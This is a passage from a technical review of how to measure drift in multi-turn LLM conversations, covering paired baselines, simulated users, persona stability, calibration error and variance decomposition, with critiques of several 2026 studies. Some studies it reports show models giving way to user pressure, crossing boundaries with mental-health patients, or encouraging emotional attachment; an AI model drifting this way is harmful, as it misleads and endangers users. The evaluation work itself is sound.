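| Version | GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1.0 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| Bulleted list | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Multi-turn, user at 1.0 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
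| Multi-turn, user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Even with the tested model and the simulated user both at temperature zero, unreliability stayed at about 30, which Laban and colleagues attribute to small early differences that grow from turn to turn. The prompts also contributed to the spread. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced unreliability from 51.0 to 30.5. Attributing the whole 51.0 to the tested model would therefore count some of the user's variation as the model's.

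The experiment comes closest to holding the last message constant when the user ends a multi-turn conversation by restating every piece as a list. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received a list on its own and 76.6 when the list came at the end of the conversation. The history evidently made the model worse at using the same information. The two messages don't match exactly, because the closing message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong.

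More turns do not always reduce performance. When Laban and colleagues gave the same two models a German document to translate, two sentences at a time, the models' scores did not fall. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs makes an earlier answer wrong. On tasks where the pieces do interact, GPT-4o's unreliability already rose from 19 with one message to 49 with two, and it reached 71 with eight.

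### Newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 627 instructions and five models. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero and scored only the final reply, so these losses are not directly comparable with those reported in 2025.

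Other work suggests that incomplete requests cause much of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found that even DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, did much worse when the user spread the instruction over several turns. The paper proposes rewriting the conversation as one explicit instruction, and argues that multi-turn replies are not inherently more variable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models to match their own answers to complete instructions can largely close the gap.

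Small losses in aptitude and large rises in unreliability do not appear together in every study either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested ten models on questions with and without access to a search system. Without search, multi-turn delivery lowered aptitude and left unreliability about the same. With search, unreliability increased for all ten models, by 5.1 to 7.8 points. These tests scored the overlap between answers on a continuous scale, which may partly explain why the changes in unreliability were much smaller than in the pass-or-fail tasks.

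The comparison has an important limitation for studying drift. Both versions contain the same information by the end, but in the early turns of the split version the model has less of it and may guess. A lower score on the split version then shows that guesses are hard to undo, which may be weak evidence about whether a model becomes less careful under pressure. The tests also measure correct answers, not risk. A safety test could use two versions of the workplace conversation. The user could mention the friendship, the manager's wishes and the deadline gradually in one version, and put all three in a single message with the request for the note in the other. If the single message produces an equally one-sided note, the gradual delivery made no difference.

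### Changing one factor at a time

A paired baseline compares two versions of each conversation that differ in a single respect. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* uses this design to measure the effect of a change of model. For each conversation e, the switch effect is:

δ(e) = score when A writes the early replies and B the last − score when B writes them all

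Pairing removes differences in difficulty between conversations. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions of each conversation, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.13. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.009, compared with 0.020 for two unrelated sets of 200 conversations.

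The researchers tested every combination of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. CoQA asks questions about a passage of text, and Multi-IF adds new format or wording requirements over three turns. The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 200 conversations at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping the two versions of each conversation together, and calculated the average effect. They did this 1,000 times and used the spread of the averages to calculate a confidence interval, with the BCa method to correct for bias and skew.

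With nine models there are 72 ways to switch from one to another. At the 95% level, 16 switches had a detectable effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, when chance alone would produce about four. The effects on CoQA were at most about 4 points out of 100. On Multi-IF they were larger, and some switches raised scores while others lowered them. GPT-5-nano met all the requirements 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies than when it had written them itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 8 points less often after replies from GPT-5-nano than after its own.

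Two features of the design make these effects harder to interpret. The Multi-IF score depends partly on how well the first model handled the early requirements, as the paper acknowledges, so it does not isolate how the second model responds to the history. Each model's eight comparisons also share one set of no-switch conversations. If those conversations happened to score low, all eight switches would look better than they were. Repeating the no-switch conversations would show how much their scores vary.

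The same approach can show whether a model's own earlier replies affect its later behaviour. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged." The model then wrote a new final reply. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool-calling tasks but fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks, probably because the model had lost useful drafts. Replacing the replies with filler of about the same length had nearly the same effect, so the shorter history does not seem to explain the result.

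They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model did worse in them than when given the complete instruction. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the score. This probably overstates the effect of the replies, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and a conversation chosen for its bad result will often do better on a second run even if nothing changes. Even at temperature zero, only 43 of 60 selected effects stayed in the same category (better, unchanged or worse) across three runs.

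As a control, the researchers therefore reran the later turns of 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations without replacing anything. Compared with these reruns, replacing a reply raised the score by an average of 8.5 points. It helped in 57 of 219 cases, made no difference in 127 and did harm in 35. Drift experiments that start from conversations with alarming endings need the same control.

### Giving the model and the user different values

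Pressure from a user is only one reason why a model's replies may change, and a model may also have tendencies of its own. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tried to separate the two by varying what both sides of a conversation promoted. They wrote ten scenarios about trade-offs between two legitimate values, either universalism (concern for others) against power, or self-direction against security. The tested model and a simulated user each promoted one of the two values or neither:

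| Condition | Tested model promotes | Simulated user promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Neither | Neither |
| User only (two versions) | Neither | One of the values |
| Same direction (two versions) | One of the values | The same value |
| Opposite directions (two versions) | One of the values | The other value |

The study ran three models for ten turns, five times per set-up, with four steering methods. Two used written instructions and two altered the model's activations. The first user message in each scenario was always the same. A simple classifier scored each reply by estimating how strongly the model's activations represented each value.

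All three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction in the baseline. When only the user promoted a value, the models tended to follow. When the two sides promoted opposing values, the one the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side promoted it.

In the conversations about self-direction and security, Qwen3-14B moved 0.87 units towards security between the first and last turns in the baseline, where neither side promoted anything. When the user promoted security, the model moved 1.18 units, so the user's push added only 0.31. When the user promoted self-direction, the model still moved 0.70 units towards security, 0.17 less than in the baseline. Without the baseline, an evaluator might overestimate the effect of the first push and conclude that the second had backfired.

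Part of this movement may come from the prompts. The researchers wrote the first message by hand to introduce a dilemma, and a language model wrote the rest. Qwen's replies expressed self-direction most strongly at the first turn and much less afterwards. Some of that drop could be a response to the different kind of message. Asking a probe question at each depth would help test this.

The design controls what the simulated user promotes but not what it writes, since it responds to each reply. Liscio and colleagues used only one model to play the user and did not check the classifier's scores against human judgments. Some activation steering appeared to prevent drift, but a steady value score means little when the text has collapsed into repetition. In one set-up with Qwen, the replies scored only 21.5 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 83.5 in the baseline.

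### Scripted and adaptive users

A scripted user follows a plan regardless of what the model writes, while an adaptive user responds to the model's replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in mental health conversations. GPT-5.2 played 50 fictional patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. GPT-5.2 also judged whether a reply had crossed a boundary, for example by promising that the patient would definitely be fine, and the conversation ended if it had.

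The models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations with scripted patients and 88% of those with adaptive ones, but they did so much earlier with adaptive patients. In the conversations where a crossing occurred, the first came at turn 4.64 on average with adaptive patients and at turn 9.21 with scripted ones. The bootstrap intervals for this difference excluded zero for all three models.

The type of patient also affected how the models compared. With scripted patients, DeepSeek-Chat failed in 98% of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86% and Grok-3 in 78%. With adaptive patients, all three failed at about the same rate. Grok-3 failed earliest on average with scripted patients, and DeepSeek-Chat did with adaptive ones.

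These results don't show how much of the difference comes from adaptation itself. Cheng and colleagues instructed the adaptive patients to press harder and reach the boundary sooner, while the scripted ones worked up to difficult subjects gradually. An adaptive patient that followed the scripted patient's schedule would be a better comparison. In the adaptive version, the program that judged each reply also planned the patient's next message, so a mistaken judgment could affect both the conversation and its score.

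The main advantage of a script is that every model receives the same user messages. Evaluators can pair the results by turn, repeat the test later and attribute differences between models to the models themselves. But a fixed message may not fit the reply before it. If the workplace bot has already refused to write the HR note, a script in which the user thanks it for the draft no longer resembles a real conversation. The model may react to the mismatch, and such mismatches will be most common for models that depart furthest from the expected replies.

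Adaptive users avoid this problem and can find failures that a fixed script would miss, because people rephrase requests and follow up on promising answers. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) objects that tests like those of Laban and colleagues keep the user's behaviour fixed, so they cannot show what users do once replies get worse. A real user might correct the model or start again, and either could stop a drift that continues in the test.

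When each prompt depends on the model's earlier replies, different models face different prompts. A model that gives way at the second turn may get a much riskier request at the third than a model that held firm, and its score will then rise partly because of that request. The score is a fair measure of what happens in use, where an early concession can lead to worse requests, but a poor measure of how differently two models would treat the same request.

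Evaluators can combine the methods by letting an adaptive user talk to each model and asking every model the same probe question at several points in the conversation. They ask it in side branches so that it doesn't affect the main conversation, though the histories before the question will still differ between models. They can also save the user's messages from a conversation with one model and replay them to another. If the second model does better with those messages than with a user who adapts to it, the difference comes from the user's adaptation.

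## Experiments that measure repeat variance and drift together

Few experiments measure both how much a model's scores vary between identical runs and how much they change during a conversation. Three studies from 2026 did so on the same models. In two, the models played patients with a psychological condition, and in the third, they stated their confidence in their answers. These studies did not score risk, but they show that a model can have repeatable scores and still drift, and that a scoring error can look like either.

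### Personas with ADHD

Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human participants need the models to stay in character. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models did so when instructed to speak as an adult with strong, moderate or few symptoms of ADHD, and included a control condition with no character.

The first experiment had 3,473 separate conversations, about 50 for each combination of model, persona and prompt wording. In each one, the model described a typical workday and then completed a 12-item questionnaire about its symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three models that had not seen the instructions read the description and filled in the observer version of the questionnaire. The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple follow-up questions. The researchers collected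 self-reports and observer ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona | Observer rating, turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 | Change in rating | Change in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 | −3.5 | +0.2 |
| Moderate symptoms | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Few symptoms | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| No character | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.79 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

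The averages for strong personas come from about 410 conversations, so the 3.5-point fall has a standard error of roughly 0.2 and is too large to be due to chance.

Ratings that varied less between conversations were not more stable within them. Across separate conversations, the ratings of strong personas had a standard deviation of 2.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.63 for GPT-5.1, including some variation from the three prompt wordings. Within conversations, Claude's ratings fell by 1.6 points and GPT-5.1's by 5.5.

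The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The persona instruction was still in the context when the model answered the questionnaire, so it could give answers that matched the persona by restating the instruction, regardless of how it had spoken in the conversation. Asking the workplace bot whether its advice is fair would have the same weakness.

### How a 3.5-point fall became 1.3% of the variance

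Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also split the variance in the observer ratings by source. Persona accounted for 80.3%, differences between conversations for 5.7%, model for 4.0%, prompt wording for 1.8% and turn for 1.3%. The remaining 6.9% was unexplained. They read turn's small share as confirming "high temporal stability", although two of the four groups had clearly moved.

Their statistical model has a single effect for each turn, shared by all personas, so it averages the falls of 3.5 and 2.4 points with the slight rises in the other two groups. The average rating over all conversations was about 9.4 at turn 6, 8.3 at turn 12 and 7.7 at turn 18. The variance of these three averages is about 0.7.

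The total variance is about 55, mainly because the researchers deliberately chose personas that differ greatly. Dividing 0.7 by 55 gives the published 1.3% share for turn. The same calculation for strong personas alone gives about 22%. A share of variance depends on everything else that varies in the experiment, so adding more extreme personas would make the same drift look smaller. Reporting a separate turn effect for each persona, in points, would have shown the fall.

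### Ratings of a growing transcript

At each checkpoint, the observers rated the whole conversation so far. If their ratings worked like averages, the early turns would still count towards the rating at turn 18 and hide some of the change. The ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would correspond to about 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4 for the three blocks of six turns, a fall of 6.1 points.

But the observers may also have judged longer texts differently. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention this possibility and also suggest that the conversation may have moved to topics that gave the character fewer chances to show symptoms, or that the neutral partner may have given the character little to react to. Rating each block separately, in random order, would test whether transcript length affected the ratings.

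The study did not rate the first turn either. Strong personas averaged 20.0 in the separate workday descriptions, 2.5 points higher than at turn 6, so some of the fall may have happened before the first checkpoint, although the two tasks differ.

The observers also agreed less as the conversations went on. Their intraclass correlation, the share of variance in individual ratings that reflects real differences between the conversations, fell from .83 at turn 6 to .75 at turn 12 and .69 at turn 18. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such ratios also depend on how much the rated texts differ, so the observers did not necessarily become less accurate. In a simulation with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the texts differed moved one reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

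In the ADHD study, the strong and moderate personas had moved closer to the others by turn 18. If the observers' errors had stayed the same size, this narrowing would have lowered the correlation from .83 to about .77. The correlation fell further than that, which suggests that the errors grew.

The three observers also used the scale differently. In the long conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave strong personas an average of 19.0, which was 9.0 points higher than GPT-5.1's average. Subtracting one turn's score from another's would cancel a constant gap, but this gap was only 6.1 points in the separate descriptions, so it depended on the kind of text. Five psychologists rated 20 of the separate descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the models (.95), but this check didn't cover the long transcripts in which the drift appeared.

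### Personas with eating disorders

Several of the same researchers then ran a similar pair of experiments in which they knew what the scores should be. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) based five personas on published case reports that include the real patient's score on a standard questionnaire. Scores run from 0 to 6, with higher scores indicating a more severe disorder. The researchers left the patients' scores out of the instructions.

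The researchers ran each combination of six models, five personas and three levels of detail up to 50 times in separate conversations. They also held conversations with five of the models, each using nine scripted questions on three topics. After each topic, the model completed the questionnaire and three observer models rated only that part of the conversation. The topics came in random order, so a change of topic can't explain an average change between the first and last questionnaires.

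| Model | Standard deviation between runs, as a share of the average | Change within conversations | Average error against the patients' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | +0.21 | +1.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.6% | +0.08 | +1.65 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2.3% | +0.09 | +1.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | +0.22 | +1.81 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 7.7% | −0.09 | +0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | Not tested | +1.58 |

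All four rises were statistically significant, but the fall for GPT OSS was not. For Claude, 3.2% of the average score is about 0.16 points, so its drift of 0.21 was only slightly larger than the usual difference between a single run and the average. An evaluator could easily miss it in one conversation. Comparing the first and last questionnaires in 100 conversations made it detectable by reducing the standard error to about 0.02.

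The models' scores were highly repeatable but had a large error. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models' average scores for that persona ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. More repeats would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong score, and drift moved four models further from the correct score. The patients' scores are single measurements and contain some error, but Haase and colleagues argue that this error is too small to explain such a large, consistent gap.

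The scores were repeatable partly because the scale has an upper limit. Scores for concern about body shape and weight were close to the maximum of 6 for every persona, which left little room for them to vary or rise. For Gemini, the body-shape score rose only from 5.91 to 5.94 within conversations, while the score for dietary restraint rose by 0.74. The overall score averages four such subscales, so it rose by only 0.22.

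The smallest changes may not be drift. Each model answered the questionnaire in the same conversation as the interview, so if its earlier answers remained in the context, it could have copied or exaggerated them later. Scores on the first questionnaire also differed by an average of 0.08 points from the matching scores in the separate conversations, so a minor difference in procedure changed scores by as much as DeepSeek's entire drift.

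The observer ratings are inconclusive. Agreement among the three observers was between .14 and .43, although the narrow range of scores probably lowered it. The observers rated GPT 5.4's later answers as less severe than its earlier ones, while GPT 5.4's own scores rose.

### Confidence in one conversation and in five

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* compared five turns of one conversation with five separate conversations that each asked the same question. Each model answered five factual, five technical and five open-ended questions in each condition. Confidence scores run from 0 to 1.

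For Claude Sonnet 4.6, average confidence fell by 0.032 between the first and fifth turns (p = .029). It fell by only 0.004 between the first and fifth repetitions, which is about one standard error and consistent with no change. The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not statistically significant.

Claude's fall in confidence comes almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, where it dropped by 0.094. Its confidence did not change on factual questions and fell by 0.002 on technical ones. One of the supposedly neutral follow-up messages asked what the model was "most and least confident about", which could encourage doubt. According to the paper, the confidence estimates came from that message, but it appeared only once per conversation. The paper doesn't explain how it obtained estimates for both the first and fifth turns.

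The second measure was calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The calculation sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but only 60% are correct, the error is 0.30. The results were:

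| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one conversation | .352 | .115 | .344 | .076 | .320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated question | .292 | .055 | .059 | .095 | .112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one conversation | .331 | .199 | .332 | .066 | .333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeated question | .327 | .005 | .006 | .006 | .005 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | .355 | .196 | .484 | .059 | .629 |
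| GPT-5.2, repeated question | .354 | .123 | .077 | .084 | .144 |

Each repetition was a fresh conversation, so Gemini could not have learned from the earlier ones. The paper nevertheless describes the fall from .327 to .005 as a "natural calibration improvement" that comes from seeing the question again and that a continuing conversation prevents. The order of the five results should not matter, and reversing it would make the same results look like a sudden deterioration.

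All three models had their highest error on the first repetition. If order made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 5 for one model and 1 in 125 for all three, so the measurement probably changed after the first repetition.

The scoring of the open-ended questions is the most likely cause of the sharp fall in calibration error. These questions had no single correct answer, and a chart for Claude shows that almost none of its answers to them counted as correct. If a model is nearly certain about all 15 answers and the scorer marks only the five open-ended ones wrong, the calibration error is about 5/15 = .33, close to the first value for every model. If the scorer later leaves out those five answers or marks them correct, the error drops to almost zero. The paper acknowledges that its accuracy scores for open-ended questions may be noisy and that the fall occurs mainly on those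 questions.

Its statistics also suggest that some scores were missing. For a test of this kind, the effect size is 4F / (4F + d), where F is the test statistic and d depends on the number of questions. With 15 questions, d should be 14 × 4 = 56, as the paper reports. But its three effect sizes, .791, .308 and .466, are correct only if d is 24, the value for seven questions.

The results within conversations also look faulty. For all three models, the error is high at the first, third and fifth turns and low at the second and fourth. The paper calls Gemini's error "flat" at about .333, which is true only of the odd turns. Three models from different companies seem unlikely to all become well calibrated at every second turn, but a scoring program that treated some turns differently could easily produce this pattern.

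### Repetition as a check on the instrument

Evaluators can also use repeated questions to test the measurement itself by plotting the scores in the order they collected them. In fresh conversations with an unchanged model, the scores should vary around a constant level. A trend, or a first result unlike the rest, means something other than the conversation has changed.

In the confidence study, the confidence measure passes this check because average confidence changed by at most 0.006 between the first and fifth repetitions, within two standard errors of zero for every model. The fall in Claude's confidence is still only weak evidence of drift because it depends on five questions. Calibration error fails the check, so the calibration results are not evidence of drift.

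A trend across repetitions can come from the scorer or from a change in the replies. The provider may have updated the model, for example, or the application may have passed saved notes from one conversation to the next. To find out which, an evaluator can score the saved replies again in a random order. If the trend still follows the order in which the model wrote them, the replies changed. If it disappears or follows the new order, the scoring caused it.

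Repeating a question can't reveal whether transcript length affects the scorer's ratings, because the repeats have similar lengths. To test for this, an evaluator could insert a reply of known quality early in some transcripts and late in others, and check that the scorer rates it the same.

Zhu recommends a related check, the "gold-computed null", in which evaluators calculate the same statistic from scores known to be correct. In one test, a reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for a judge model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. The middling value therefore mainly reflected the answers in the test rather than the judge's errors.

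### Separating run, conversation, turn and scorer

The studies share a basic structure, which a single equation can describe:

y = μ + Tₜ + C + CTₜ + R + S + STₜ + e

Here μ is the average score at the first turn, and y is one score for one reply at turn t. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | What an evaluator needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, Tₜ | Average change since the first turn | Comparable measurements at several turns |
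| Conversation, C | How far one conversation is above or below the average throughout | Several conversations |
| Conversation by turn, CTₜ | How much one conversation drifts more or less than the average | Several conversations, each measured at several turns |
| Run, R | Variation between replies to an identical context | Several replies to each context |
| Scorer, S | How strict a scorer is | Several scorers |
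| Scorer by turn, STₜ | How much a scorer's standard changes during the conversation | Several scorers at every turn |
| Rescoring, e | Variation when a scorer rates the same reply again | Several ratings of each reply |

Repeat variance is the variance of R, and drift is Tₜ for the average conversation or Tₜ + CTₜ for a particular one. If a design leaves out one of these repetitions, two of the terms can't be separated. The ADHD study measured each conversation once per checkpoint and averaged its three observers, so its 6.9% of unexplained variance combines run-to-run variation with differences in how the conversations and personas drifted.

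Residual variance can include more than run-to-run noise, even when a study has many runs. In the separate eating-disorder conversations, the model accounted for 49% of the variance, the persona for 14%, the level of detail for 1% and the residual for 35%. That residual includes consistent differences between models in how their scores varied by persona. Claude gave the persona with binge eating disorder an average of 4.72 and the one with purging disorder 4.08, while GPT OSS gave them 3.98 and 4.84. The analysis had no term for such reversals, so it counted them as residual variance.

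*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) estimated several of these terms in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. A simulated user became increasingly attached to the chatbot, and two judge models rated whether each reply encouraged the attachment. After accounting for the tested model and the type of pressure, differences between whole runs made up 17.9% of the remaining variance and the simulated user's character made up 3.1%. The other 78.9% includes changes from turn to turn, because the equation had no term for turn.

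A 3.1% share of the variance can still matter, because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation between characters was √(3.1 / 78.9) ≈ 0.20 times the residual standard deviation, above the 0.15 limit that Singh and colleagues had set in advance for calling it negligible.

The choice of judge had a larger effect on the conclusions. The two judges' scores ranked the eight tested models in almost the same order, but led to different verdicts on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons against conversations without pressure. In seven of the 24, one judge's scores rose while the other's fell. One judge gave the lowest score to over half of all replies and the other gave it to fewer than a tenth, so the second judge's scores had less room to rise.

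The largest source of variance differs from test to test. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scores on all nine measures varied more between repeated trials of a scenario than between scenarios. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of score variance to judges giving different ratings to the same reply. In a safety benchmark analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), differences in the judges' strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and repeated calls less than 0.5%. Repeated calls added considerable noise to the scores of single replies, but averaging removed most of it.

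Using several scoring models and several prompts makes ratings more reliable. In artificial data from Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), five runs of one model and prompt raised the reliability of a rating only from .74 to .78, whereas four ratings from two models and two prompts raised it to .88.

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to plan a drift experiment. Suppose they measure the first turn and one later turn in K conversations, with n replies to each context and J scorers. If the terms are independent, the variance of the estimated average drift is:

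σ_C² / K + 2σ_R² / (K × n) + σ_S² / J + 2σ_e² / (K × n × J)

σ_C is the standard deviation of drift between conversations, σ_R that of repeated replies, σ_S that of the scorers' changes in standard, and σ_e that of repeated ratings. Constant differences between conversations or scorers cancel in the subtraction, so they do not appear.

Suppose these values are 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. With 20 conversations, five replies per context and one scorer, the standard error is 0.056. Ten times as many conversations would reduce it only to 0.051, because they all depend on the same scorer. Using three scorers for the original 20 conversations would reduce it to 0.038, but only if the scorers' standards change independently. If all three become more lenient as transcripts grow longer, averaging their scores will not remove the error.

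## Whether drift accumulates, levels off or reverses

Most of the tests described so far last between 3 and 20 turns, but real conversations can last for hundreds. An evaluator who wants to predict later behaviour from a short test has to assume something about how drift develops. If it accumulates, a model that seems safe at the tenth turn may be dangerous at the hundredth. If it levels off early, ten turns may be enough to measure all of it.

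### Three accounts of drift

Drift could accumulate steadily, settle at a new level or happen in sudden jumps. The table gives an example of each for a single risk score, without noise:

| Account | Step changes | Displacement at turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 0.02 at every turn | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Settling | 0.20, then half as much at each turn | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
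| Jump | 0.40 at turn 7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An evaluator who compared only the first and twentieth turns would get nearly the same result in all three cases. Distinguishing them requires looking at the turns in between. Path length doesn't help, because noise makes it grow in every case. Jamshidi and colleagues claim that drift accumulated linearly in their stress test, which would require displacement to keep rising at a constant rate. Displacement can't rise forever on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score may also level off because it has reached the maximum.

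Averaging across conversations can hide sudden jumps. Suppose that each conversation can jump only once, by 0.40, and that until it does, it has a 10% chance of jumping at each turn after the first. The average displacement is then 0.04 at the second turn, 0.14 at the fifth, 0.25 at the tenth and 0.35 at the twentieth. This smooth curve looks like gradual settling, although no single conversation changes gradually. An evaluator has to look at individual conversations to tell the two patterns apart.

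### The equilibrium account

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off. They measured how far each tested model's token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, and found that the divergence fluctuated within a band instead of growing.

Their first experiment was an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to summarise a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Each later message asked for something that conflicted with these rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations about shopping and flights, in which the tested models played the customers. In some runs of both experiments, the researchers inserted reminders of the original goal.

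Their theory is that noise pushes the divergence Dₜ around while a restoring force pulls it back to an equilibrium level, D*. Without reminders, it gives the bound:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + ε / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of a deviation that carries over from one turn to the next, and ε is the largest possible random disturbance (not a tolerance threshold). If λ is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as the conversation continues, and only the effect of the random disturbances remains.

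To test for a restoring force, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + error

A negative slope b means that high values of D tend to fall at the next turn and low values tend to rise. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, the value of D at which the line predicts no change. All the reported slopes are negative, which has been interpreted as evidence of a restoring force.

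### Why noise gives the same slope

Independent random readings also produce a negative slope, even though nothing pulls them back towards their average. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, so the roll after a six is 2.5 lower on average, and the roll after a one is 2.5 higher.

The same reasoning gives the exact slope. Suppose that the divergence at each turn is a constant c plus an independent error eₜ with variance σ². The change from one turn to the next is eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. A regression slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis:

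b = Cov(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, eₜ) / Var(eₜ) = −σ² / σ² = −1

The share of variance that the line explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

R² = (σ²)² / (σ² × 2σ²) = 1/2

The estimated equilibrium is c, the ordinary average. The published results for the rewriting task are close to these values, especially in the baseline runs of GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama model:

| Model and condition | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
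|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readings (theory) | −1 | 0.5 | The average |
| GPT-4.1, baseline | −0.957 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, baseline | −1.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, baseline | −1.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

If the pull were gradual, with a share λ of each deviation surviving to the next turn, the slope would be λ − 1 and R² would be (1 − λ)/2. With 80% surviving, the slope would be −0.2 and R² would be 0.1. A slope of −1 means that nothing survives, so the divergence at one turn does not help to predict the divergence at the next. A restoring force could be removing each deviation within a single turn, or there might be no such force because deviations don't carry over in the first place. The regression can't distinguish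 these two cases.

It is also weak evidence against accumulation, because each line seems to rest on only seven points. Eight turns give seven changes, and the rank correlations published with the slopes are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven pairs of values. A quantity that wandered with no pull towards any level would have a slope near 0 in a long series, but typically around −0.6 in one this short. The plotted divergence stays within a band for eight turns, which is evidence against rapid growth but does not show what would happen over eighty.

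The slope of −2.444 is more likely to be a poor estimate than a sign of growing oscillation, because it is based on seven points and has a standard error of about 1.0. Taken literally, it contradicts the theory, since each deviation would change sign and become 1.44 times as large at the next turn, and the swings would grow about thirteenfold in seven turns. A stable process needs a slope between −2 and 0, and the paper's bound requires one between −1 and 0, which only the GPT-4.1 baseline satisfies.

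A better test would ask the model the same probe question at every turn and sample two replies. The evaluator would use one reply to measure the current level and the other to calculate the change to the next turn. Random variation in the first reply would then no longer create a negative slope.

### Reminders and a moving reference

Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall in equilibrium divergence when they added reminders, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. GPT-4.1 had the largest proportional fall, from 1.8 to 0.6, but its divergence was measured against itself and should have been almost zero with or without reminders.

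The customer service results favour reminders more clearly. With reminders, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% for the three models tested, and a judge model rated how well they kept to their goals 0.47 to 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale. The size of the effect is uncertain because another table in the paper lists divergences less than a tenth as large for the two Llama models, with much larger proportional reductions. The experiment also had no control with an inserted message unrelated to the goal, so any interruption might have produced some of the improvement.

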